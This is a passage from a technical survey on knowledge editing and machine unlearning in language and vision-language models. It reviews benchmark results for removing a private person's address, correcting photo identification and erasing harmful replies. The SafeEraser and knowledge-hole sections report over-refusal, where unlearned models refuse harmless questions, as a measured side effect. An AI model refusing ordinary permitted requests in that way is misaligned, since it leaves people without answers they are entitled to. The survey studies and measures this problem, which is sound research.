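| MEMIT | 13.8% | 14.5% | 17.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 1.4% | 10.2% | 15.7% |
| ZeroUnlearn-GD | 0.0% | 5.1% | 12.4% |

ZeroUnlearn-GD removes the most but loses about 40% of the accuracy on neighbouring facts. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, it lowered the probability of the old answer only from 33.8% to 25.3%, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning (25.1%). ROME hardly changed the model in these tests but destroyed it in those by Li and colleagues, so these comparisons depend heavily on how each group ran its baselines.

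Lin and colleagues also plotted the layer's outputs for the forgotten facts before and after the edit. The two sets form separate clusters with ZeroUnlearn but overlap with AlphaEdit and MEMIT. Lin and colleagues take the separation as confirmation that the information is gone, but it shows only that the outputs moved. If the output for each fact moved to its own new position, a classifier could still learn to tell the facts apart. The original information may also reach later layers through the connections that bypass the edited MLP.

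### How far the change spreads

Mara Lind's address is linked to other facts, such as her nearest tram stop and the people who live with her. If the edit doesn't extend to the tram stop, the model can still reveal it, and a stranger could use it to find her street. But an edit that affects too many related facts might make the model refuse to say where her employer is.

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, studied this kind of spread in 13 text-only models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. Like *Editing as Unlearning*, the paper treats editing and unlearning as one optimisation problem. The change to the model has to bring its answers to some questions close to a target, keep its answers to others stable, and stay small. Editing uses a corrected fact as the target and unlearning uses a neutral one. The team had GPT-4o arrange facts about biology, economics, history and physics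 in hierarchies, from broad concepts to specific details. They then changed facts at each level with AlphaEdit or ReLearn, an unlearning method.

Their main result is that edits spread too far and unlearning doesn't spread far enough. The scores behind it are weak evidence because both come from accuracy on linked questions. The over-spreading score for editing is one minus that accuracy, and the under-spreading score for unlearning is the accuracy itself. An editing method and an unlearning method with the same accuracy would therefore get different diagnoses.

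The errors in open-ended answers are better evidence, although GPT-4o did the grading:

| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Old fact still given | 20% | 35% |
| Related facts changed | 35% | 15% |
| Contradictory answers | 30% | 12% |
| Worse on unrelated tasks | 18% | 10% |

In one example, an edit to the year scientists discovered DNA's double helix also changed the model's date for RNA. This does not settle what a refusal edit would do, because Luo and colleagues compared two ways of rewriting a fact. They trained even the unlearning method towards a new fact rather than a neutral answer. The unlearning method was faster, taking about 1.5 hours for 10,000 examples on one H100 processor, compared with 6 hours for AlphaEdit.

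### Editing neuron paths in vision-language models

A different group, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, brought editing and unlearning together for images. Their method, MIP-Editor, looks for the neurons that carry a fact in both the vision encoder and the language backbone. A neuron here is one unit inside an MLP. The method works in four steps:

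1. **Find the path for text.** Start at the first backbone layer and choose the neuron that contributes most to the correct answer, then choose the best neuron in the next layer given those already chosen, and so on. To measure the contribution, raise the activations of the chosen neurons in steps from zero to their normal values, add up the gradients of the answer's probability along the way, and multiply by the normal activation.
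2. **Find the path for images.** Do the same in the vision encoder, with squared gradients of the log-probability. Kunhao Li and colleagues consider these a better guide there because visual features are highly redundant.
3. **Prune.** Set the activations of the chosen neurons to zero.
4. **Retrain only those neurons.** At one layer l, push the internal state h for forget-set inputs towards a random direction, and hold the state for retain-set inputs in place.

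The loss in the last step is

‖h′(x_f) − λ‖h(x_f)‖u‖² + γ‖h′(x_r) − h(x_r)‖²

where x_f and x_r are inputs from the forget and retain sets, h′ is the changed state, u is a random vector of length one, and λ and γ are weights. So MIP-Editor edits neurons but has no new answer as its target. Pruning alone achieves little forgetting. Without the push towards a random direction, the model answered 43.6% of image questions in the forget set correctly, compared with 39.2% before any change, and its accuracy on text questions fell only from 49.6% to 42.8%. Both paths are necessary too, since with the text path alone the model still answered 36.0% of image questions in the forget set correctly, and with the image path alone 32.0%, compared with 4.8% for both together.

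The tests used MLLMU-Bench, which has 500 fictional people and 153 celebrities. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy before and after was:

| People to forget | Image questions, forget | Text questions, forget | Image questions, retain | Text questions, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39.2% → 4.8% | 49.6% → 9.6% | 37.7% → 58.2% | 47.2% → 36.8% |
| 10% | 37.2% → 5.2% | 54.8% → 36.4% | 37.9% → 45.3% | 46.6% → 46.2% |
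| 15% | 38.7% → 6.7% | 49.9% → 33.1% | 37.5% → 55.7% | 47.0% → 46.4% |

Kunhao Li and colleagues emphasise the top row, where the model forgets on both image and text questions. When it has to forget more people, it still fails on questions that show their photos but keeps about two thirds of its accuracy on questions that give their names. That would be a poor result for Mara Lind's address, because a stranger who knows her name could still get it by asking. The rise in accuracy on retained image questions is also odd for a method meant to preserve knowledge, and probably comes from extra training on the retain set.

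An accuracy of 4.8% may even be too low. The model picks from listed options in these tasks, so a model without the fact would sometimes pick the correct one by chance. If the model is avoiding the correct option, it still has some information about which option is correct.

Other tests were less favourable. When LLaVA-1.5-7B had to forget 5% of the people, its accuracy on their photos fell only from 56.8% to 38.4%. On CLEAR, a benchmark of 200 fictional authors, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 3.2% on photos in the forget set, but also from 73.4% to 24.1% on retained photos. Kunhao Li and colleagues treat CLEAR as supplementary because small changes in training settings often make models collapse on it.

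In one sample answer, the changed model replaces the forgotten facts with false ones. Asked to describe a picture of Hina Ameen, a fictional author, holding a book in a rocky landscape, it describes "Maria Garcia" with a map in a lush meadow. *Editing as Unlearning* would class such a misleading answer as untrustworthy. Given a real photo of Mara Lind, the model could answer with a stranger's name, which is the sort of mistake the maintainer set out to correct.

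### Refusal edits on photographs

None of these experiments shows what happens when ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit is used to change the answer to a photo question into a refusal. Li and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Luo and colleagues used only text, while Kunhao Li and colleagues compared MIP-Editor with gradient-based methods and another neuron-pruning method. *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) provides a suitable benchmark of 500 image questions, each with rewordings, altered images and neighbouring questions, and tests methods that delete an answer against attacks that try to recover it.

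The earlier sections suggest how such an edit might fail. An edit tied to the last token of "Mara Lind" may not take effect when the prompt shows her face instead of her name, and an edit computed from one photo may not work on another. Refusals could also spread to other questions, as edited answers did in the overfitting experiments. The model might decline every question about Mara Lind, including her profession, or every question about where somebody lives.

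A maintainer who tries this should therefore edit the answers to the name question and several photo questions, then check the model's answers about Lind's address, her profession and other people's addresses. If users can reach the model only through a service the maintainer controls, a refusal that passes these checks may be enough. If the weights are public, the refusal should not count as deletion unless it also passes the extraction tests described later.

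## Removing facts and harmful behaviours with unlearning methods

Every edit described so far needs a replacement answer, even if it is only "I don't know". Most unlearning methods instead train the model until it fails on the forget set, and use the retain set to limit damage to its other abilities.

### The main objectives

The table below shows what each training method minimises. L_f and L_r are the averages of −log p for the correct answers in the forget set and the retain set, where p is the probability the changed model gives an answer and p₀ is the probability the original model gave it. KL(p₀ ‖ p) measures how far the changed model's probabilities have moved from the original's. The vectors h and h₀ are the internal states of the changed and original models at a chosen layer, u is a random unit vector, and the maintainer sets α, β and c.

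| Method | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −L_f |
| Gradient difference | −L_f + L_r |
| KL minimisation | −L_f + KL(p₀ ‖ p) on the retain set |
| NPO | (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), averaged over the forget set |
| SCRUB (in outline) | KL(p₀ ‖ p) on the retain set − β KL(p₀ ‖ p) on the forget set |
| RMU | ‖h(x_f) − cu‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖² |

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. If the model gives a token to be forgotten the probability p, a training step lowers that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. This effect is weak while the model gives the token a high probability (0.01 at p = 0.99) and strongest when that probability is close to zero (0.99 at p = 0.01). Continued training damages other knowledge that depends on the same weights. Gradient difference lowers the score just as strongly, but also trains on the retain set to repair the damage.

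NPO, short for negative preference optimisation, weakens the push as the model forgets. With r = p/p₀, its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

Both r and w start at 1. When the address is a thousand times less likely than at the start, w is 0.67 for β = 0.1 and 0.12 for β = 0.4, so NPO with a small β behaves much like gradient ascent. SCRUB uses the original model as a teacher. It trains the changed model to match the teacher's probabilities on the retain set and move away from them on the forget set.

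Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model to change an internal state rather than its answer. Forget-set inputs then produce a meaningless vector, cu, at one layer, which leaves later layers with little information for retrieving a fact. MIP-Editor, described in the previous section, uses a variant of the RMU loss.

### Pruning neurons

MANU switches neurons off instead of retraining them. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, run the model on forget-set and retain-set examples, with images and as text only, and record how each MLP neuron in the vision encoder and the backbone responds. If Z_m is a neuron's mean activation on inputs with images and Z_t its mean on text, the first of their four measures is

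|Z_m − Z_t| / (Z_m + Z_t)

The second measure uses the same ratio for how often the neuron is clearly active, and the third uses it for squared activations and takes the square root. The fourth measures how much the activations vary. The neuron's importance is the sum of the four measures. MANU divides each neuron's importance on the forget set by its importance on the retain set, and sets the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero.

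This is an odd way to find a fact that both a photo and a name can retrieve, because a neuron that responds equally to Mara Lind's photo and to her name scores zero on the first three measures. On the first measure, for example, a neuron with a mean activation of 3 for both scores 0, while one with 3 for the photo and 1 for the name scores 0.5.

Pruning a few neurons still had some effect. Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on MLLMU-Bench, the benchmark of fictional people, where the model had to forget 10% of the people. Pruning 2% of the neurons lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 49.2% to 38.4% on the forget set and from 46.7% to 44.9% on the retain set. Pruning 10% of the neurons lowered accuracy by only another 3.6 points on the forget set but by another 10.7 on the retain set. Idefics2-8B, another vision-language model, showed a similar pattern.

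### Erasing the face and keeping the facts

Mara Lind might accept that a model can state she is an architect and object only to strangers using it to identify her from a photo. Association removal would address her objection, but it would also undo the earlier correction of her photo.

Ordinary unlearning is bad at removing visual knowledge while keeping textual knowledge, because image and text questions pass through the same backbone. In *MMUnlearner*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent on image questions about fictional people, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on those questions fell from 45.8% to 43.2%. Its accuracy on text questions about the same people, which should have stayed the same, fell further, from 38.4% to 32.5%.

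MMUnlearner therefore limits which weights the forgetting step may change. It computes the gradient of the loss on two sets of questions. Set T contains image questions about the people to forget. Set P contains text questions about the same people, as well as image and text questions about everyone else. For each weight θⱼ,

mⱼ = 1 if (∂L_T/∂θⱼ)² ≥ (∂L_P/∂θⱼ)², and 0 otherwise

The squared gradient roughly measures how much a weight matters for a set of questions. Gradient ascent on the forget set changes only weights with mⱼ = 1, while training on the retain set may change any weight.

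*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and freezes the language backbone. The method prunes some neurons in the vision encoder, then trains only the visual side with a mask like MMUnlearner's. It adds a loss term β‖v − v₀‖², where v₀ is the original projector's output for a retained image and v is the new projector's output. This term directly penalises changes to the visual representations that should be preserved, so its training signal doesn't have to pass back through the whole backbone.

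| Multiple-choice accuracy on MLLMU-Bench | Forget set, image | Forget set, text | Retain set, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 45.8% | 38.4% | 45.2% |
| Gradient difference | 40.0% | 33.6% | 44.3% |
| MMUnlearner | 31.2% | 34.2% | 44.2% |
| Visual knowledge distillation | 29.8% | 35.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 55.2% | 55.0% | 56.0% |
| Gradient difference | 54.4% | 52.8% | 38.8% |
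| MMUnlearner | 44.0% | 54.4% | 56.0% |
| Visual knowledge distillation | 42.8% | 54.6% | 56.0% |

Both methods target the right part of the model, but much of the recognition remains. Distillation also has only a small advantage over MMUnlearner. Wang and colleagues show a larger gap on Qwen2-VL because they list MMUnlearner's retained image accuracy as 52.6%, whereas Huo and colleagues report the 56.0% given above.

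Distillation does matter when the backbone is frozen. Training only the visual side of LLaVA, without a mask or distillation, cut accuracy on photos of forgotten people to 15.8%, but accuracy on retained photos also fell to 20.5%, so the model had lost much of its ability to recognise anyone. Retained accuracy was 39.1% with a mask alone, 40.7% with distillation alone, and 45.0% with both.

Text accuracy fell from 38.4% to 35.8% with the full method, and to 24.0% without the mask and distillation. This does not fit the description of the method, because freezing the backbone should leave text-only answers unchanged, as in the projector edits described earlier. Perhaps the text questions came with a blank image, as in some other benchmarks, or perhaps the backbone was not fully frozen. For MMUnlearner, Huo and colleagues describe the text questions as reserved for evaluation, but their mask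 formula uses text questions about the people to forget, information the baselines did not have.

Neither method controls what the model answers instead of the forgotten fact. After unlearning with MMUnlearner, the model was asked about a photo of a fictional architect and answered that the person was a marine biologist. It still gave the right year of birth when the question used the person's name.

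### Nine methods on real people and landmarks

The results so far in this section all concern invented people whom the models learned about through fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* tests unlearning on knowledge that models acquired in pretraining. Its benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 real concepts (people, landmarks, car brands and fruits). Each concept has five training examples and ten test examples, which use different photos and reworded questions. The questions are multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank or open-ended, and come with an image or as text only.

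The comparison covers the six objectives in the first table, MANU, IDK, which trains the model to refuse forget-set questions, and LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training on unrelated answers. All except MANU train a low-rank adapter of rank 16 for eight epochs (passes through the data). Each method's settings are tuned separately, using only training examples.

Tuning each method's learning rate separately matters because a shared rate can determine which method performs best. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, RMU clearly outperformed KL minimisation at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ but did much worse than it at 5 × 10⁻⁵. When the benchmark used IDK to make Qwen3-VL-8B forget fruits, three of the four learning rates barely changed the model's performance on fill-in-the-blank questions with images.

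The table gives multiple-choice accuracy on the test examples, with image questions before the slash and text questions after it.

| Method | Qwen3-VL-8B, forget | Qwen3-VL-8B, retain | LLaVA-1.5-7B, forget | LLaVA-1.5-7B, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.82 / 86.32 | 86.69 / 85.25 | 74.86 / 79.89 | 72.29 / 80.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 67.76 / 65.97 | 64.83 / 67.90 | 64.76 / 65.87 | 60.97 / 66.37 |
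| Gradient difference | 13.91 / 31.10 | 56.70 / 68.09 | 4.33 / 0.00 | 48.49 / 69.29 |
| KL minimisation | 88.81 / 86.10 | 86.76 / 85.12 | 47.26 / 30.81 | 68.87 / 79.31 |
| NPO | 68.63 / 66.17 | 65.44 / 68.37 | 72.08 / 79.34 | 69.18 / 77.93 |
| SCRUB | 3.07 / 41.22 | 84.11 / 87.04 | 19.17 / 75.19 | 69.50 / 80.03 |
| RMU | 2.48 / 83.91 | 84.34 / 85.28 | 4.54 / 74.11 | 65.74 / 75.86 |
| IDK | 65.17 / 86.38 | 53.84 / 90.43 | 60.81 / 71.82 | 69.69 / 76.26 |
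| LLMU | 86.17 / 83.76 | 84.78 / 83.94 | 66.84 / 73.50 | 65.06 / 77.05 |
| MANU | 49.65 / 35.62 | 76.31 / 65.08 | 60.14 / 70.35 | 63.78 / 74.75 |

RMU is the clearest case of association removal. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it cut accuracy on image questions from 88.82% to 2.48%, while accuracy on text questions stayed at 83.91%. Gradient difference removes whole concepts but also badly damages knowledge the model should keep. On LLaVA, accuracy on retained image questions fell from 72.29% to 48.49%.

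Under the benchmark's criterion, a method removes the whole concept if image and text scores both fall. Gradient ascent and NPO meet this criterion, as does gradient difference, but on Qwen3-VL-8B the first two lower accuracy on retained concepts about as much as on forgotten ones. NPO lost 20 points on image questions about forgotten concepts and 21 on those about retained ones, which is better described as general damage than as concept removal.

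The very low scores are suspect, as they were for MIP-Editor. The sample questions offer four options, so guessing would give about 25%. A model that scores 2.48% or 0.00% is either avoiding the correct option or often failing to choose one.

GEMMU ranks the methods by their average retain score minus their average forget score, across all three kinds of question. SCRUB comes first on Qwen3-VL-8B and gradient difference first on LLaVA. MANU, which outperformed gradient difference in the tests by Liu and colleagues, comes fifth and sixth. But a method can also rank higher by teaching the model more of the retained facts. On LLaVA, gradient difference raised accuracy on retained fill-in-the-blank text questions from 65.79% to 87.52%. This raised its average retain score from 56.8 to 62.6, even though it lost 24 points on the multiple-choice image questions.

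### Why invented facts are easier to forget

GEMMU also includes 40 fictional authors and 40 fictional landmarks, which the models learn through fine-tuning before unlearning begins. With the same settings, NPO removed much of this knowledge in the first epoch, while knowledge of real faces and landmarks faded far more slowly. This casts doubt on how well results on invented people apply to a real person whose address has been on the web for years.

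This difference arises because fine-tuning adds a change Δ to weights θ₀ that never held the fact. Subtracting Δ removes the fact and restores the original model with all its knowledge intact. Pretraining adds a fact along with the rest of the model's knowledge, and the maintainer has no earlier model without that fact to go back to.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* derives a lower bound on the cost of removing such a fact. Let one score measure the knowledge to forget and another the knowledge to keep, for example as the average log-probability of the right answers. Forgetting requires the first score to fall by at least γ. The proof makes three assumptions about weights near the original ones:

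1. Moving the weights by a distance d changes the first score by at most Kd.
2. The slope of the second score at the original weights is at most ε₀, because the model is already close to its best on retained knowledge.
3. Any move of length d also lowers the second score by at least μd²/2, on top of the effect of the slope.

The first assumption means that the weights must move by at least γ/K. The other two mean that a move of length d costs at least μd²/2 − ε₀d. If ε₀ is less than μγ/(2K), this expression increases from d = γ/K onwards, so the smallest possible move gives the bound:

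cost ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

With K = 2, μ = 4, γ = 0.5 and ε₀ = 0.1, the weights must move by at least 0.25, and the average score of the retained answers falls by at least 0.125 − 0.025 = 0.10. If the scores are log-probabilities, a drop of 0.10 makes the retained answers about 10% less likely on average.

The third assumption is too strong for a real network, because it requires every change to the weights to harm retained knowledge. A language model has an input vector for each token. Suppose "Lind" is a single token that appears in none of the retained questions or answers, and that the model stores its input and output vectors separately. The maintainer could overwrite the input vector for "Lind" and disrupt the model's answers to every question that names her, without affecting the retained score. A broader retain set would leave fewer such changes, so forgetting may still usually harm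 retained knowledge, but the proof does not establish this for actual models. The paper calls the assumption strong and treats the bound as conditional.

The benchmark results also conflict with the second assumption. On Qwen3-VL-8B, SCRUB lowered the forget scores but raised the average retain score from 71.5 to 75.4, so the original model was not close to its best on the retain questions. The measured difference between real and invented concepts is better evidence than the bound.

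### When a low score means breakdown

GEMMU cannot show how low a forget score should go, because nobody has a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that never learned about GEMMU's landmarks. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) built a setting that has such a reference model. They fine-tuned three LLaVA-family models on 1,000 questions from MMBench or ScienceQA, two general question sets, and designated 100 as the forget set. For each fine-tuned model, they also trained a reference on the other 900 questions.

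The references still answered 77–85% of the omitted questions correctly, since much of what they needed was general knowledge. An unlearned model that gets only 20% right has therefore gone too far. Khan and colleagues measure how far a model is from the reference by adding the differences in forget accuracy (FA) and retain accuracy (RA):

D = |FA − FA_ref| + |RA − RA_ref|

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMBench, the reference scored 0.81 on the forget set and 0.96 on the retain set. The original model scored 0.99 and 0.95, so its distance from the reference, adding the absolute differences on the two sets, was 0.19. A badly damaged model with scores of 0.20 and 0.40 would have a distance of 1.17, even though its lower forget score looks much better.

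They require three checks before anyone interprets such scores:

- **The model must have learned the forget set.** Its accuracy there has to exceed the reference's by at least 15 percentage points, and no forget question may also appear in the retain set. MMBench's 4,377 rows contain only 1,175 different questions, so a random split put copies of about half the forget questions in the retain set.
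- **The scorer must distinguish right answers from wrong ones.** One lenient scorer, used without listing the options in the prompt, gave an untrained model 87% for the correct letters and 84% for wrong letters.
- **The training code must do what it is meant to do.** Training for only one epoch, or including the prompt in the loss, almost eliminated the memorisation that unlearning was supposed to remove. Neither mistake produced an error message.

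MLLMU-Bench failed the first check, at least with the training recipe used. The model trained on the forget questions answered only 18.9% correctly, compared with 6.2% for the reference model. This small gap makes it hard to compare unlearning methods. The multiple-choice tests in MANU and MMUnlearner started from higher accuracies, but had no reference model to show how much of that accuracy came from training on the profiles.

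Khan and colleagues then compared 234 unlearned models, made with six methods and three learning rates. Among the 64 models whose retain accuracy fell below 70%, those with lower forget scores tended to be farther from the reference (rank correlations of −0.88 to −0.99). Among the other 170, those with lower forget scores tended to be closer to the reference, although the correlation was weaker (0.47). At the highest learning rate on MMBench, the methods' ranking by forget score was the exact reverse of their ranking by distance.

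Models whose scores came close to the reference's still differed from it internally. Of the 170 models that had not collapsed, 132 had accuracies closer to the reference's than the original model's were, but 159 had internal states farther from the reference's.

In a further test, LLaVA was trained on several orderings of the answer options, so that it memorised the content rather than the letters. Of the ScienceQA forget-set questions that the unlearned models got wrong in the original order, they got 25% right in all the other orders tested, compared with 6% for the reference. On MMBench, the figures were 9% and 7%, so how often supposedly forgotten answers were recovered depended on the dataset.

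A maintainer who wants to delete Mara Lind's address has no model retrained without it for comparison, but can build a rough substitute from questions about people who are absent from the training data. If each question offers four addresses, the model should choose the right one about as often for Lind as for those people. The maintainer should try several learning rates and reject any model whose retain accuracy has dropped sharply. The best remaining model is the one whose accuracy on Lind is closest to its accuracy on the absent people, which may not be the one with the lowest forget score, since that model may have learned to avoid her address.

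### Harmful replies and over-refusal

A maintainer cannot remove a harmful behaviour by replacing a single answer, because instructions for making a weapon, for example, can take many forms, and the same question may be harmless with a different picture. *SafeEraser* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) treats removing such behaviour as an unlearning problem. Its benchmark has 3,000 images, 2,400 of them harmful, and 28,800 question-answer pairs in three equal parts. The forget set pairs harmful images and questions with harmful answers that LLaVA-1.5-7B produced. The retain set contains harmless questions about the same images and topics. The third part combines questions from the forget set with harmless images.

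That third part addresses a side effect of unlearning, which is that the model may learn to refuse a question regardless of the picture. If the forget set pairs a picture of a bomb with the question "How do I make this?", the model may also refuse that question for a picture of a cake. Chen and colleagues measure this with the safe answer refusal rate, the share of such harmless pairs that the model fails to answer. To reduce it, they also train the model on the original model's answers to harmless pairs, a step they call prompt decoupling.

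| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmful replies | Harmful questions refused | Safe answer refusal rate | General benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.1% | 10.3% | 0.0% | 64.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 15.3 |
| Gradient difference | 2.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 26.1 |
| Gradient difference with decoupling | 2.8% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 50.7 |
| Refusal training | 0.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.7 |
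| Refusal training with decoupling | 0.2% | 100.0% | 30.3% | 64.4 |

Almost every method stops the harmful replies, but the gradient methods do so by making the model produce meaningless text. Only refusal training makes it decline, and it also damages general ability the least. Refusal training resembles knowledge editing in that it gives the model a new kind of answer, so an edit-like method works best even for a behaviour that can't be described as a single fact. These figures measure only the model's outputs, not whether it still holds the harmful knowledge.

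The safe answer refusal rate also seems to count nonsense as a refusal, because the model scored 100% on it after gradient ascent despite refusing none of the harmful questions. The summary of *SafeEraser* reports a 79.5% reduction from decoupling, but in the detailed results the rate falls from about 100% to 27–32%, a reduction of roughly 70%. Even the best version fails on more than a quarter of harmless pairs.

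The relative weights of the losses also matter. When Chen and colleagues gave the forget loss a weight of 1.5 and the other two losses 0.25 each, gradient difference with decoupling returned to a safe answer refusal rate of 100%. With weights of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, the rate was 28.0%.

### Objects that are not in the picture

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that the picture does not show. *EFUF* (Xing, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a caption that mentions an aeroplane's landing gear when it is not visible in the photo. The maintainer can't delete the idea of landing gear, because the same words are correct for other photos. The model should instead unlearn the habit of mentioning objects without evidence in the image.

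EFUF builds the training data from the model's own captions, without people having to label them:

1. The model writes captions, and the method extracts the objects they mention.
2. CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a text matches an image, compares each object with different parts of the picture. The best match gives the object's score.
3. Clauses about objects with very low scores become the forget examples, and clauses about objects with high scores become the positive examples. Whole captions with a high average score help to preserve fluent writing.

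Training then minimises

L = L_pos + λ₁L_neg + λ₂L_sent

L_pos and L_sent are the ordinary losses on the positive clauses and on the whole captions. L_neg is the negative of the ordinary loss on the forget clauses, so minimising it is gradient ascent on that loss. The method applies gradient ascent only to the clause with the invented object.

Xing and colleagues first checked the scores on 200 captions with hand-labelled objects. For MiniGPT-4, real objects averaged 28.3 and invented ones 25.4, so the two groups overlapped considerably. Extreme scores were more reliable, as only 0.6% of objects scoring above 32 were invented and only 2.3% of those scoring below 23 were real. LLaVA's figures were similar. The method can find clear examples with little effort, but it may miss an invented object that suits the scene. Landing gear, for example, is a plausible match for part of an aeroplane.

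Xing and colleagues report fewer invented objects across several models, with no loss in text quality. Their method does not need the matched pairs of good and bad captions that other training methods for this problem usually require. Gradient ascent on a clause still lowers the probability of all its words, including the harmless ones around the invented object, so the other two losses have to compensate.

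### Damage to harmless neighbours

Harmful instructions share much of their form with useful ones. Both may, for example, give step-by-step directions for filling one thing with another. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether unlearning damages these shared patterns. It takes phrases and structures from *SafeEraser*'s harmful answers, builds harmless tasks around them, and has GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 10. A knowledge hole is one of these tasks that the original model could do but the unlearned model cannot.

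The forget set had 6,128 harmful examples, and the retain set had an equal number of ScienceQA questions.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, harmful replies | LLaVA-1.5-7B, quality on harmless tasks | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, harmful replies | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, quality on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 7.17 | 17.0% | 7.19 |
| KL minimisation | 60.3% | 2.85 | 24.8% | 7.13 |
| NPO | 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.0% | 1.02 |
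| Refusal training | 5.4% | 3.96 | 5.6% | 2.67 |
| RMU | 0.0% | 1.47 | 0.0% | 1.19 |
| SPAR | 0.0% | 7.07 | 80.3% | 7.16 |

RMU is the clearest example of hidden damage. On LLaVA, it eliminated the harmful replies and raised the score on MM-Vet, a general benchmark, from 23.8 to 25.3. The damage showed up on the harmless tasks, where quality fell from 7.17 to 1.47. Refusal training caused a different problem, with the model refusing about a third of the harmless tasks.

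You and colleagues conclude that existing methods systematically produce such holes, but the results in their table are less uniform. NPO broke both models, which scored zero on every general benchmark, so ordinary tests would have caught the damage. KL minimisation left no noticeable hole in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but it did not reduce the harmful replies either. Their choice of retain set probably makes the holes larger, since they deliberately kept the ScienceQA questions far from the harmful material. *SafeEraser*'s retain set includes harmless questions about the same images and topics, and might protect more of the neighbouring tasks.

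The proposed remedy, SPAR, tries to keep the shared patterns out of the forgetting step. For each harmful answer, it uses a frozen reference model to find the two strongest directions in the internal states, on the assumption that these represent general sentence structure. It filters those directions out before computing the forget loss. It also trains the model on the harmful answers with their content words masked and the image left blank, so that training still reinforces the structure. The reference model has to stay frozen, because harmful replies stayed at 70.8% when SPAR found the directions in the model being trained.

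On LLaVA, SPAR removed the harmful replies and barely changed quality on the harmless tasks, but on Qwen2.5-VL-3B it raised the rate of harmful replies from 17.0% to 80.3%. You et al. suggest that Qwen's internal states, which have half as many dimensions as LLaVA's, do not separate structure from content well enough, and that SPAR wrongly treated the model's existing refusals as general sentence structure. Maintainers cannot assume that a method proven safe on one model will be safe on another.

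Some harmless knowledge is related to Mara Lind's address, such as where her office is, how to get to a museum, or how to write an address on an envelope. The maintainer should put some of these examples in the retain set and keep others for testing, because a general benchmark is unlikely to include them.

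## Testing with new wordings, new images and linked questions

Suppose the maintainer has changed the model so that it correctly names Mara Lind in one photo and no longer gives her address when somebody asks "Where does Mara Lind live?" Users will upload other photos of her and word their questions differently. The model should name her correctly in nearly all of these cases and never give her address.

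### Two different demands

Average accuracy is a fair measure of the correction. If the model names her correctly in 95 of 100 new photos, most users get the right answer, and the other five cases are ordinary mistakes. The worst case matters for the deletion, because a stranger needs only one wording that brings out the address. If 2% of possible wordings still did, a test of 50 random wordings would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of missing them all. Somebody who tried 200 random wordings would have a 98% chance of getting the address, and a determined stranger would try to pick wordings more likely to work.

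A right answer to a linked question is a success after the correction but a failure after the deletion. The corrected model should be able to get from a new photo to Lind's profession, whereas after the deletion it should not be able to answer "Which tram stop is nearest to her home?" High generality for the name is therefore no evidence that the address can't be recovered, and it lets a stranger get her name from more photos.

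### Making a correction hold on new inputs

An edit computed from one photo often fails on another. The maintainer could collect more photos of Lind and train on all of them, but this is slow for thousands of corrections. *Beyond Binary Edits* (2026) generates variants inside the model instead. Its method, ASAM, works as an addition to editors such as MEND and WISE:

1. Turn the photo and the question into an internal vector z. Starting from a random point close to z, take one step in the direction that most increases the loss on the new answer. Keep the total change δ within ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is 0.001. Four such variants stand in for difficult new photos and wordings.
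2. Run the original and the variants up to the edited layer, scale each resulting vector to length one, and stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix H.
3. Calculate the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of H, which measure how strongly the rows line up along each of several perpendicular directions. Then add the following term to the editing loss, where τ is a constant:

L_align = −log(e^(σ₁/τ) / Σⱼ e^(σⱼ/τ))

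This term is smallest when all the rows lie along one direction. The paper's supporting proposition also claims that the vectors are identical exactly when HHᵀ, the matrix of their inner products, has rank one, but rank one guarantees only that they agree up to sign. For example, the opposite vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) give an HHᵀ with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which has rank one. The singular values of H are √2 and 0, the same as for two identical unit vectors, so the loss is the same in both cases. The mistake probably does little harm in practice, because variants this close to the original start out almost parallel to it.

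The gains on E-VQA, the question-answering half of MMEdit, vary widely between models:

| Model | Generality without ASAM | Generality with ASAM | Image locality with ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 84.80% | 93.97% | 9.73% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 98.86% | 99.00% | 56.75% |
| LLaVA | 64.00% | 64.67% | 7.01% |
| Qwen2-VL | 68.80% | 69.97% | 7.17% |

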